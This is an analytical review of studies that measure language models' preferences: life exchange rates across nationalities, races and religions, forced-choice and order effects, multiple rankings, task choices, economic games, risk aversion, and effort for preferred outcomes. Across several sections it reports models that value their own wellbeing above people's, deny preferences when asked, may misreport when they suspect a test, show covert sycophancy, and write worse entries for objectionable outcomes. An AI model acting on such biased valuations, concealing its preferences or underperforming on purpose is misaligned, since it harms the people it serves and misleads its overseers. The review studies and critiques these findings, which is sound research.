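To compare quantities, the researchers used outcomes such as a certain number of people from one country surviving a terminal illness. For each group $X$, they fitted a curve to the utilities for different numbers $N$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

The constant $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person, and $a_X$ fixes how quickly utility rises with the number saved. Each doubling adds the same amount, $a_X\ln 2$. To find how many people from group $X$ are worth as much as $N_Y$ people from group $Y$, set the two utilities equal and solve for $N_X$:

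$$N_X=\exp\left(\frac{a_Y\ln N_Y+b_Y-b_X}{a_X}\right)$$

If both curves have the same slope $a$, this simplifies to $N_X/N_Y=\exp((b_Y-b_X)/a)$. For example, if $a=0.5$ and saving one person from $Y$ has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one from $X$, the exchange rate is $\exp(2.3)$, or about ten people from $X$ for one from $Y$.

The slope has a large effect on this number:

| Slope $a$ | Chance of choosing $Y$, one life against one | Exchange rate |
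|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | about 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 87% | about 10 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 87% | about 100 to 1 |

The middle column assumes variances that sum to one. All three models favour $Y$ equally often when the numbers are equal, but the last one's choices hardly change with the number of people who survive. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from insensitivity to numbers or from a strong preference between groups.

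GPT-4o's exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life comes from curves of this kind. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both well above those in the United States. It valued one atheist's life about as much as the lives of ten Christians. Mazeika and colleagues stress that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

"Utility Engineering" then compares how much models value the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. The paper calls this selfish. But it isn't clear what a year in full health would mean for an AI, or whether a model takes "you" in the questions to mean an AI. A critic who repeated part of the experiment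 on GPT-4o mini found that it valued these years much more for "you" alone than when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant. Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from the model answering as a human reader would.

### The same question for newer models

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (2025), the blogger Arctotherium used a similar method on models released after GPT-4o to compare how they value people of different races, sexes, religions and immigration statuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued nonwhite racial groups almost equally, but valued white lives only about one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results to GPT-5.

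Differences by sex were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two thirds of a woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Grok 4 Fast was the only model approximately neutral on both race and sex. Arctotherium suspects that xAI, Grok's developer, made it neutral deliberately, but the company has not confirmed this.

So GPT-4o is not the only model with unequal ratios. But one result suggests that the models may be responding to words more than to people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so this can't be a ranking of the people themselves. Writers who use the first term tend to be more sympathetic to them.

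### Forced choice and the neutral answer

A forced choice between "A" and "B" gives a model no way to answer that all lives are equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, therefore retested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries with two rating scales. The first had four points, each favouring one country or the other, and the second added "No preference" in the middle. They presented every pair of countries in both orders and repeated the test three times.

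GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues tested whether the unequal treatment persists, but they could not check the ten-to-one ratio because they averaged the ratings and did not fit exchange rates.

Mazeika and colleagues' method can represent indifference. If a model always answers "A" when it has no preference between two outcomes, it will choose each one half the time once their order varies, and the two will have equal fitted utilities. Forced choice alone can't turn complete indifference into a consistent preference for Japanese over American lives, so GPT-4o must lean towards Japanese lives when it has to choose.

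But GPT-4o could lean one way when forced to choose and still prefer, on reflection, to treat people equally, as Bigman and Gray's results on saving men or women suggest people do. Its neutral answer could also reflect a lean too weak to affect its judgment. Or post-training may have taught it to declare that all lives count equally, whatever it would choose. Varying the number of people saved on each side, while still offering the neutral answer, would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-4o also declared no preference between saving one person and saving ten, "No preference" would be a refusal to compare lives, not a statement that they have equal value.

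Khan and colleagues also dispute that models' preferences are stable in general. In five models, reversing an answer scale or asking for text instead of a number often moved survey answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they changed the language, punctuation or option labels, or put the question after a long programming task.

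These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a stable overall ranking doesn't guarantee that small differences between groups of people are stable. The main set of outcomes runs from asteroid impacts to gifts of $500,000, and rewording rarely moves an outcome from one end to the other. If the utilities had a standard deviation of 1 and each rewording added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, two versions of the ranking would have a correlation of 0.92. But each version would put two outcomes 0.2 apart in the wrong order about a third of the time.

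### When the letter decides

Some of the models' answers depend on the order of the options. When they have no clear preference, GPT-4o tends to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B". Critics took this as a sign that the preferences are weak or that the test measures something other than preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that models express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. In their example, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, as if the car and the money were about equally good. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better across many models.

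The money example is convincing evidence that a model can have order effects and still respond to content. The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence that choosing by letter means the model is indifferent. Averaging would help just as much if a habit of choosing "A" overrode a slight preference, because the habit adds noise when predicting which outcome the model will choose. The averaged result would then be close to 50/50, and the data wouldn't show the slight preference. Order effects are a good reason to distrust small differences in preference, but they can't produce large, consistent ones if the researchers have balanced the order.

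### Good news or a trade

Another objection is that preferring one of these outcomes to another isn't the same as letting one group die to save the other. The model compares two observations about the world, and could read them as two pieces of news. News that 100 people in some country have survived a terminal illness also implies that at least 100 people there had one, and may carry information about the country's hospitals.

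The claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade" lives suggests that it would do so in practice, which Olli Järviniemi objected to. A model with that willingness might recommend sacrificing ten American soldiers for one Japanese soldier, weight a charity's results by nationality, or accept more fatal accidents among American workers if it ran a company. Researchers could test this by putting the model in each situation and changing only the nationalities. The pairwise choices are very little evidence of what it would do in those situations.

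In public discussion of the paper, the researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world, and that specifying that the people would otherwise die made little difference. They also argued that hypothetical preferences deserve attention, just as we would worry about someone who professed to hate people from some country but never harmed anyone. This is a good reason to investigate such a preference, but it doesn't justify reporting it as an exchange rate.

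The size of the lean also depends on how the question describes the outcomes. When a critic reran the experiment with each option stating both who would survive and who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The original researchers also said that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one. GPT-4o's answers do lean by nationality under the original prompt, but no single exchange rate holds across prompts, so the ten-to-one figure is not a general property of the model.

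### One ranking or several

Exchange rates also assume that the choices reflect a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open post-trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma. Each pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and random letters as labels.

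Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, then

$$P(i\succ k)\geq\max\left(P(i\succ j),P(j\succ k)\right)$$

The choice between $i$ and $k$ should be at least as clear as the choice between $i$ and $j$, because $i$ is further from $k$ than from $j$ in the ranking. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ 76% of the time and $j$ over $k$ 76% of the time, but $i$ over $k$ only 60% of the time, it falls short of the condition by 0.16.

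Sampling noise will produce some shortfalls even with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted the closest single ranking they could, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones did. This was still true when they kept the wording and order fixed. The excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

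However, the condition assumes equal noise for every item, while Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the noise differ. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The model chooses the first over the second 84% of the time, but the first over the third only 75% of the time, because the third is so noisy. This breaks the condition even though there is only one ranking. So failing the test rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but not necessarily one with unequal noise, which is the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

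Unequal noise can't explain a true cycle, though. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A model that switches between several consistent rankings can produce this pattern. Suppose it uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Social choice theorists have long known of the same effect in elections.

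Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five such rankings to each set of choices. In their formula, the model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and then chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}^{(k)}=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is how often the model simply tosses a coin. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads over more of them:

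| Who chose | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35 billion | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
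| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. In most cases, models with several rankings predicted choices on held-out pairs of items at least as well as models with one ranking. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But the single-ranking models in this comparison again had no separate variance for each item. The researchers also acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could look like several rankings.

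People's choices in the Moral Machine split into three rankings. The main one, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, favors sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4's choices, and it resembled people's main one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 4 therefore reproduced something like the majority's view but not the minority's, as tuned models often do on opinion surveys. Describing Gemma 3's choices took about two rankings, and neither matched the two main human ones. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

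Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose members come from the many people who wrote its pretraining text or rated its answers. Their results on cities are a reason for caution about this description, because they show that confusion about facts can also produce several different rankings. When comparing US cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 put Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers interpret several rankings as different values in moral questions and as confusion in factual ones, but they have no independent check on that distinction. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 rankings on the Moral Machine are also close to the method's maximum of five, which looks more like disorder than a handful of coherent moral views.

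A single ranking still summarizes many choices well, especially among outcomes as different as those in *Utility Engineering*. It is less reliable for close comparisons between people, which are the basis for the exchange rates.

### Whether pretraining makes models agree

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, including models from different developers. They treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. They suggest that the cause is pretraining on overlapping text.

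Utility Engineering did not test this. Its appendix lists 33 models used in most of the experiments, all of them chat or instruction-tuned versions. Developers post-train their assistants in similar ways, often to be helpful and harmless, and this could also make the assistants' rankings alike.

More capable models produce fewer cycles, which shows that their measured utilities are less noisy, and this alone may explain some of the convergence. Suppose the underlying rankings of any two models, large or small, have a correlation of 0.9. If noise makes up half the variation in the small models' measured utilities but only a tenth in the large models', the measured correlation will be 0.45 between two small models and 0.81 between two large ones. The large models would seem to have converged, even though the underlying rankings were equally similar at both sizes.

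Another experiment in the paper shows that post-training can change the ranking. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play citizens with profiles from US census data and vote on pairs of outcomes. They then trained the Llama 3.1 8B assistant to match the votes, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its agreement with the majority vote on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training used only about 10,000 questions, so the ranking need not be fixed by pretraining, even if it first forms there.

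Testing the paper's suggestion that pretraining causes the convergence would require fitting utilities to base models and their assistant versions with the same prompts, and correcting for the difference in noise. If the suggestion is right, the base models should already agree with each other. OLMo 2 would be a good place to start, because two of its assistant versions are among the 33 models and its earlier stages are public. The prompts would need worked examples, since a base model that always chooses the first option has no ranking to compare.

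## Choices between tasks that the model must then carry out

A language model asked to choose between a kayak and a cloud storage account will receive neither, so its choice has no consequences for it. Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 assistants from ten providers choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their choices had a lot in common, and the researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of them.

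### Three sets of tasks

In the first experiment, models chose between two lists of the same kind of work, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of work were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices, most of them ranging from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. If output length alone determined the choices, a model would choose the shorter list equally often for tedious and creative work of the same output length. The researchers measured tedium aversion by how much more often the model chose the shorter list when the work was tedious.

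The second experiment used 180 questions that people had posted on the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The researchers added 20 questions in a tenth category, called "leisure". To produce these, they let the models write essays on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B read the essays and write questions that could have prompted them. Each model received 900 pairs of questions, with the two questions in each pair taken from different categories, and chose one from each pair to answer.

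The third used 180 tasks across nine economic sectors from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Some models had a strong habit of choosing whichever option came first, or second. The researchers randomized the order and fitted a formula that gives this habit its own term:

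$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+\alpha)}}$$

Here $i$ is the option shown first, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the two options, and $\alpha$ is the model's bias toward the first position. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was so strong that it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Using a single $\alpha$ assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair, so small differences in such a model's scores are not very reliable.

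### What the models preferred

The researchers report scores in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A lead of 200 points means winning 76% of the time, and a lead of 600 means winning 97%. The highest- and lowest-scoring categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart. Leisure scored highest for nearly every model, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Recommending products and making ethical judgments scored low with all 20 models.

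The researchers also had the models label questions by 15 features and estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. These are some of the effects across all models:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Leaves room for a very helpful answer | +204 |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 |
| Obscene | −463 |

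Tedium aversion was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. The second correlation is not statistically significant with only nine models.

Models agreed less about professional work than about questions. The typical rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for the question categories and 0.53 for the sectors. Scientific and technical services generally ranked high, while real estate, retail and finance ranked low.

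### Whether training could explain the preferences

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work because customers will pay for it. They have trained many models intensively on code, yet the models prefer reflecting on an abstract topic to fixing someone's computer. Nothing obvious in training explains their aversion to real estate either.

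Tedium aversion might still come from rewards for correct answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it will produce a perfect list of 80 items 45% of the time, but a perfect list of 160 only 20% of the time. Training that rewards only correct results could therefore teach a model to prefer shorter lists for the tasks that the researchers call tedious, but not for tasks like writing metaphors, which have no single right answer. The trend with capability is some evidence against this, since better models should make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at foreseeing them. Comparing each model's aversion with its error rate would help test this explanation.

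Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the leisure result. The questions were designed so that their answers resemble what the models write when given no subject. For example, an essay on fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. That question is also a request to explain a concept, the category that came second. A fairer test would use equally abstract questions, written by the same model, about subjects that models rarely choose.

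The researchers suspect that models avoid unwelcome truths because of the rewards used in training. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, and training against open flattery may have left a subtler form, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. But in ordinary use an assistant rarely chooses between two people's questions, so this preference doesn't necessarily make it less honest with the person it is answering.

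The ranking of sectors is harder to interpret because each sector has only 20 tasks, and the tasks differ in many ways besides industry. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature could explain the choices.

Pretraining could also be responsible, since people often write complaints about repetitive work. The researchers tested no base models, so they can't say which preferences came from pretraining. They also tested no people, so it is unclear whether people would rank the tasks differently. "Emergent" is therefore best read as "not deliberately trained" rather than "unrelated to training", and the first reading is plausible for several of these preferences.

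### What having to do the task adds

Economists often give participants in an experiment what they choose, so that a false answer leaves them with something they like less. A model can state a false preference for real estate on a questionnaire without consequence, but if it chooses real estate in this experiment, it has to do the real estate task. It is also hard to guess which choice would please the researchers, so a model that detects a possible test has less reason to misreport its preferences.

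A person who dislikes sorting words will be bored for an hour if they choose that task, but nobody has shown that sorting 160 words is bad for a model in any way. A model that doesn't reason first also names its choice before doing any of the work, and the conversation ends soon afterwards whichever task it picks. The choice determines what the model does next, but may not matter to the model. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does, since they define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another.

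The disposition seems to have a cause inside the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that altering an internal signal that predicts such choices strongly affects which task a model completes.

When a model must choose one of two tasks, its choice also doesn't show whether it would rather do neither. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of choice but adds the option of declining, with a utility fixed at zero, so researchers can distinguish a task that a model would turn down from one that it only likes less than another. It also presents every pair in both orders and varies who benefits, from a user who needs the result to nobody.

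### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

A model may show a preference in one kind of choice but not in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared standard economic questionnaires with games for three post-trained models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

In the 15 questionnaires, the models had to make choices such as how to divide tokens between themselves and another person, or whether to take tokens for themselves or donate to an environmental cause. The three games lasted one to five rounds, and the models knew the rule their computer-controlled partner followed. In the first game, players contributed to a fund that benefited both of them. In the second, they contributed to avoid a possible loss, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could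 run out.

The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same utility function, shown here without a constant that only sets the scale:

$$U=\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

$X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_a$ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's payoff, and the other weights are for money in general, inequality and the environment.

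In the questionnaires, all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own ($\theta_a$ near 0.5), but in every game $\theta_a$ was close to zero. The environment also had a high weight in the questionnaires and a much lower one in the games. In the game with the shared resource, its weight was almost zero for all three models.

### Separating selfishness from poor planning

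A model may contribute little because it gives no weight to its partner's outcome, or because it does not predict that contributing would benefit it later. These explanations imply different choices in different situations, so the researchers could try to distinguish them.

Suppose each token you contribute returns 0.6 tokens to you and 0.6 to your partner. You lose 0.4 and your partner gains 0.6. But if your partner copies your previous contribution, that token also brings you 0.6 in the next round, for a net gain of 0.2. With ten tokens to contribute or keep in each round, three kinds of player would contribute:

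| Player | Partner's contribution is fixed | Partner copies you, before the last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, sees only this round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Values both payoffs equally | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Abels and colleagues varied the partner's rule, the number of rounds and the payoffs over 500 scenarios per game. They then fitted preferences and planning together, using this formula for the probability of each action $a$:

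$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ describes a player who plans to the end of the game and $p_{\text{one}}$ a player who considers only the current round, which the model does with probability $\omega$. With probability $\epsilon$, the model picks one of the 11 possible contributions at random. Other parameters allow for inconsistent choices, a lower weight on later rounds and a habit of repeating the last move. The fitting procedure searches for the combinations of preferences and planning that make the observed choices most probable.

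The last round is a simpler test because there is nothing left to plan. The researchers predicted the models' choices in that round from the questionnaires alone. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

The fitted preferences also carried over between games. When the researchers told the models to adopt priorities such as protecting the environment, the preferences fitted in one game generally matched those fitted in another about as well as the instructions did. Questionnaire results usually matched them less well, particularly on money and the environment.

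Abels and colleagues concede that more than one combination of preferences and planning could fit the same choices. They also used only one description of each game. The models could not use the tokens for anything in either setting, so there is little reason to think the games revealed a selfishness hidden in the questionnaire answers. A question about sharing may simply prompt a model to answer as a generous person would, and a game with earnings may prompt it to play like someone trying to win. The study included no human participants and no base models. Earlier research has found that people's scores on such questionnaires predict their choices with real money, but this study gives good reason not to assume the same of assistants.

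### Risk and irrelevant alternatives

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a preference that all 12 of their models shared, which was a dislike of risk. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in percent. No money was at stake, so under the stricter definition these are stated preferences, although the researchers call them revealed. They fitted this utility function:

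$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

A positive $\beta$ means the model is risk-averse. Estimates ranged from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second ranks higher under Qwen's estimate, but the first ranks higher under Ministral's, so an investor's portfolio could depend on which assistant they use.

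The models almost always ranked portfolios consistently, and none preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. Their degree of risk aversion was less stable. Gemma 4's $\beta$ stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 under three wordings of the question, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.009 to 0.0002 when the same facts appeared in a more compact format, making it almost indifferent to risk. Letting Llama reason first changed its estimate to 0.005.

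Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. Under their model of choice, adding it should not change the odds of choosing one original over the other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the odds change by a factor of $r$ in either direction (so $r\geq1$), the score is $2/(1+r)$. No change scores 1, and a threefold change scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change.

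This doesn't mean Gemma 4 had the least stable ranking. Its odds react about 40 times as strongly to a difference in utility as Llama's do, so it loses far more points from the same small shift in how it values two portfolios. Its usual choice would also stay the same if the odds fell from 1,000:1 to 100:1. The problem matters most when two options are nearly equal, which is also when their order matters. Across the seven open models, position alone decided 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal utility, and none of the choices where one portfolio was clearly better.

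These results give little reason to call the preferences innate, despite the paper's title. All 12 models had been through post-training, and the researchers could set the risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B almost exactly with further training. When they aimed for a $\beta$ of 0.0045, the model's choices on new portfolios gave 0.0046. Their method for open models needs only the scores that a model assigns to "A" and "B", so it could also work on base models if they respond to the portfolios and not just to the letters.

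## Whether preferred outcomes make models try harder

Preferences affect how hard people work as well as what they choose. Someone who cares about giant pandas will probably work harder on a competition entry if winning would save some. But in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions, language models showed no sign of doing better work for outcomes they had ranked high.

### An essay competition for sixty pandas

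All seven models were post-trained: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes of the same type. In three types, the outcomes were lives saved, and they differed in the number of lives and in the religion, nationality or animal species of those saved. The fourth type was policy proposals. The researchers used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a ranking for each model and type. The least accurate of the 28 rankings predicted 88.9% of held-out choices.

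The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on what went wrong in a technical incident, and translations from Chinese to English. In an example from Ackerman's post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), the model enters an essay competition on whether cities should expand bike lanes by reducing street parking. If its essay wins, a sponsor will fund a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The prompt also states that the judges will see only the essay.

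Each model wrote two entries for every comparison. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, the other promised one from the bottom third, and everything else was the same. Three other models judged the entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes. They could also declare a tie, and 54% of the 8,400 pairs ended in one. The table shows how often the entry written for the high-ranked outcome won the remaining pairs, followed by the researchers' other comparisons, with ties left out throughout:

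| Entry whose wins are counted, and its rival | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Urged to try hard, against not urged | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
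| Harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| High-ranked outcome, against a children's hospital | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. On its own, this is weak evidence against an effect, because each combination had only about 140 pairs with a winner and needed a win rate of about 64% to pass the researchers' strict test. The pooled figure is more informative, and it is consistent with an advantage of at most three or four percentage points. If there is a small effect, it is most likely in the grant abstracts, where the interval for the win rate runs from 49.5% to 58.3%.

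### What the other comparisons rule out

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models could write better and whether the judges could recognize better writing, since otherwise the lack of an effect would mean little. They had models write for the same good cause, a health project at a children's hospital, with and without a closing plea to take the greatest possible care. Essays written with the plea won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could improve and the judges could tell. These essays were 17 words longer on average and used more rare words, while a high-ranked outcome added 0.3 words.

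The researchers chose these four tasks because urging models to try harder improves their performance on them. According to Ackerman's post, a strongly worded prompt made no difference on tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because models already do their best there. This makes some of the study's additional results uninformative, such as those from a programming test on which the models solved 57.7% of problems for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% for none.

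A much weaker cue than a direct order also improved the writing. When the prompt called the model a "world-class" essayist or translator, its output won 61.2% of comparisons against what it wrote when called "skilled". But both the plea and the role describe the writing that the prompt asks for. A model could respond to them and still ignore a sentence about what a sponsor will fund.

The results for harmful outcomes show that the sentence about the sponsor can affect the work. One such outcome was research on biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write an entry, and the researchers removed those replies. The remaining entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries for a competition with no sponsor.

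This result also complicates the study's conclusion, because a model that writes worse when good work would fund a weapon is responding to an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman didn't fit utilities to the harmful outcomes, but those outcomes would surely rank near the bottom. Something similar may have happened with the policies. In the 10% of pairs with the widest gap in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman's post attributes this advantage to worse work for the lowest-ranked policies, not better work for the highest-ranked. Typical policies at the bottom were a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty.

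The evidence suggests that promising a good outcome doesn't improve a model's work, but that a sufficiently objectionable outcome may worsen it. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and a milder form of that refusal could explain the worse work without assuming that the model wants the outcome to fail.

### Objections and replies

Several readers of the post, and the researchers themselves, raised other explanations. One is that the models were already writing as well as they could. A related problem is that a motivated model might try equally hard for both outcomes. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by $\Delta p$, the outcome is worth $u$ more than nothing, and the effort costs $c$. Then it is worth trying harder if

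$$\Delta p\cdot u>c$$

For a model, $c$ may be close to zero. Saving 1,000 people is better than saving one, but both are good, so a model that cared about both would write its best essay each time, and the judges would split evenly, as they did.

The results in the last row of the table successfully answer both points. Entries for high-ranked outcomes did no better than entries for the children's hospital, which clearly lost to entries written after the plea. The models were therefore not doing their best even for the outcomes they ranked highest. Quality also did not rise with utility when the researchers compared these entries with ones for which the prompt promised nothing, even with 1,000 human lives at stake.

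The replies about disbelief are less convincing. One reader thought the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman answered that harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that models reasoning in writing rarely voiced suspicion and far more often took the offer at face value. But a model trained to avoid helping with weapons may hold back even if it thinks the scenario is fictional. The written reasoning is better evidence, but the main experiments ran without it. The researchers tested it only on the essays, where high-ranked outcomes still made no difference. A model can also treat a scenario as unreal without writing that down. Looking for signs of disbelief in the models' internal activity, as the reader suggested, would be a stronger test.

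Another suggestion was that post-training breaks the link between preference and effort. Developers reward an assistant for good work whatever the work is for, so it may learn to disregard the purpose. This would explain the finding without undermining it, because the assistants people use would still not try harder for outcomes they rank higher. But it would limit how far the finding extends to models trained differently.

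Testing base models would help, but the study included none. There is at least one reason to expect base models to act on their preferences more than assistants do, although Ackerman saw none. People often write better when they care about the result, and a base model that continues a passionate campaigner's letter might reproduce the better writing too. Even then, it might only be predicting how a motivated person writes.

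No people took part either. Ackerman agreed that a human comparison would be valuable but said that it was beyond the project's scope and budget, and that his point held without one. It does hold for these models, but it doesn't show that they differ from people, as the paper implies when it contrasts the models' preferences with those that motivate "biological creatures". Perhaps a person who wants to win an essay competition would write equally well for one stranger's life and for a thousand. Nobody will know how much ordinary human motivation would affect the results until someone runs the same competition with human writers.

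### Reported motivation

One reader offered Nahum and colleagues' study as contrary evidence, since the models in it tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating and to do better on them. Ackerman replied that the study didn't use rankings of outcomes from paired choices, which other researchers have taken as signs of human-like values. Ackerman added that it compared different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task fixed and changed only the consequences of doing it well. A model's motivation rating for a task may in effect be a prediction of how well it will do.

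The second answer is persuasive about the link with quality. Nahum and colleagues' tasks included counting from one to a billion, which a model can rate low and do badly simply because it is impractical. When the models rated different aspects of their motivation, a combination of high mastery and low fear correlated at 0.80 with the overall rating, so expected success seems to be a large part of what the ratings measure. The evidence from choices is also a little weaker than it first appears, because the researchers stopped the output once the model had named and briefly justified its choice, even though the prompt told it to carry out the task.

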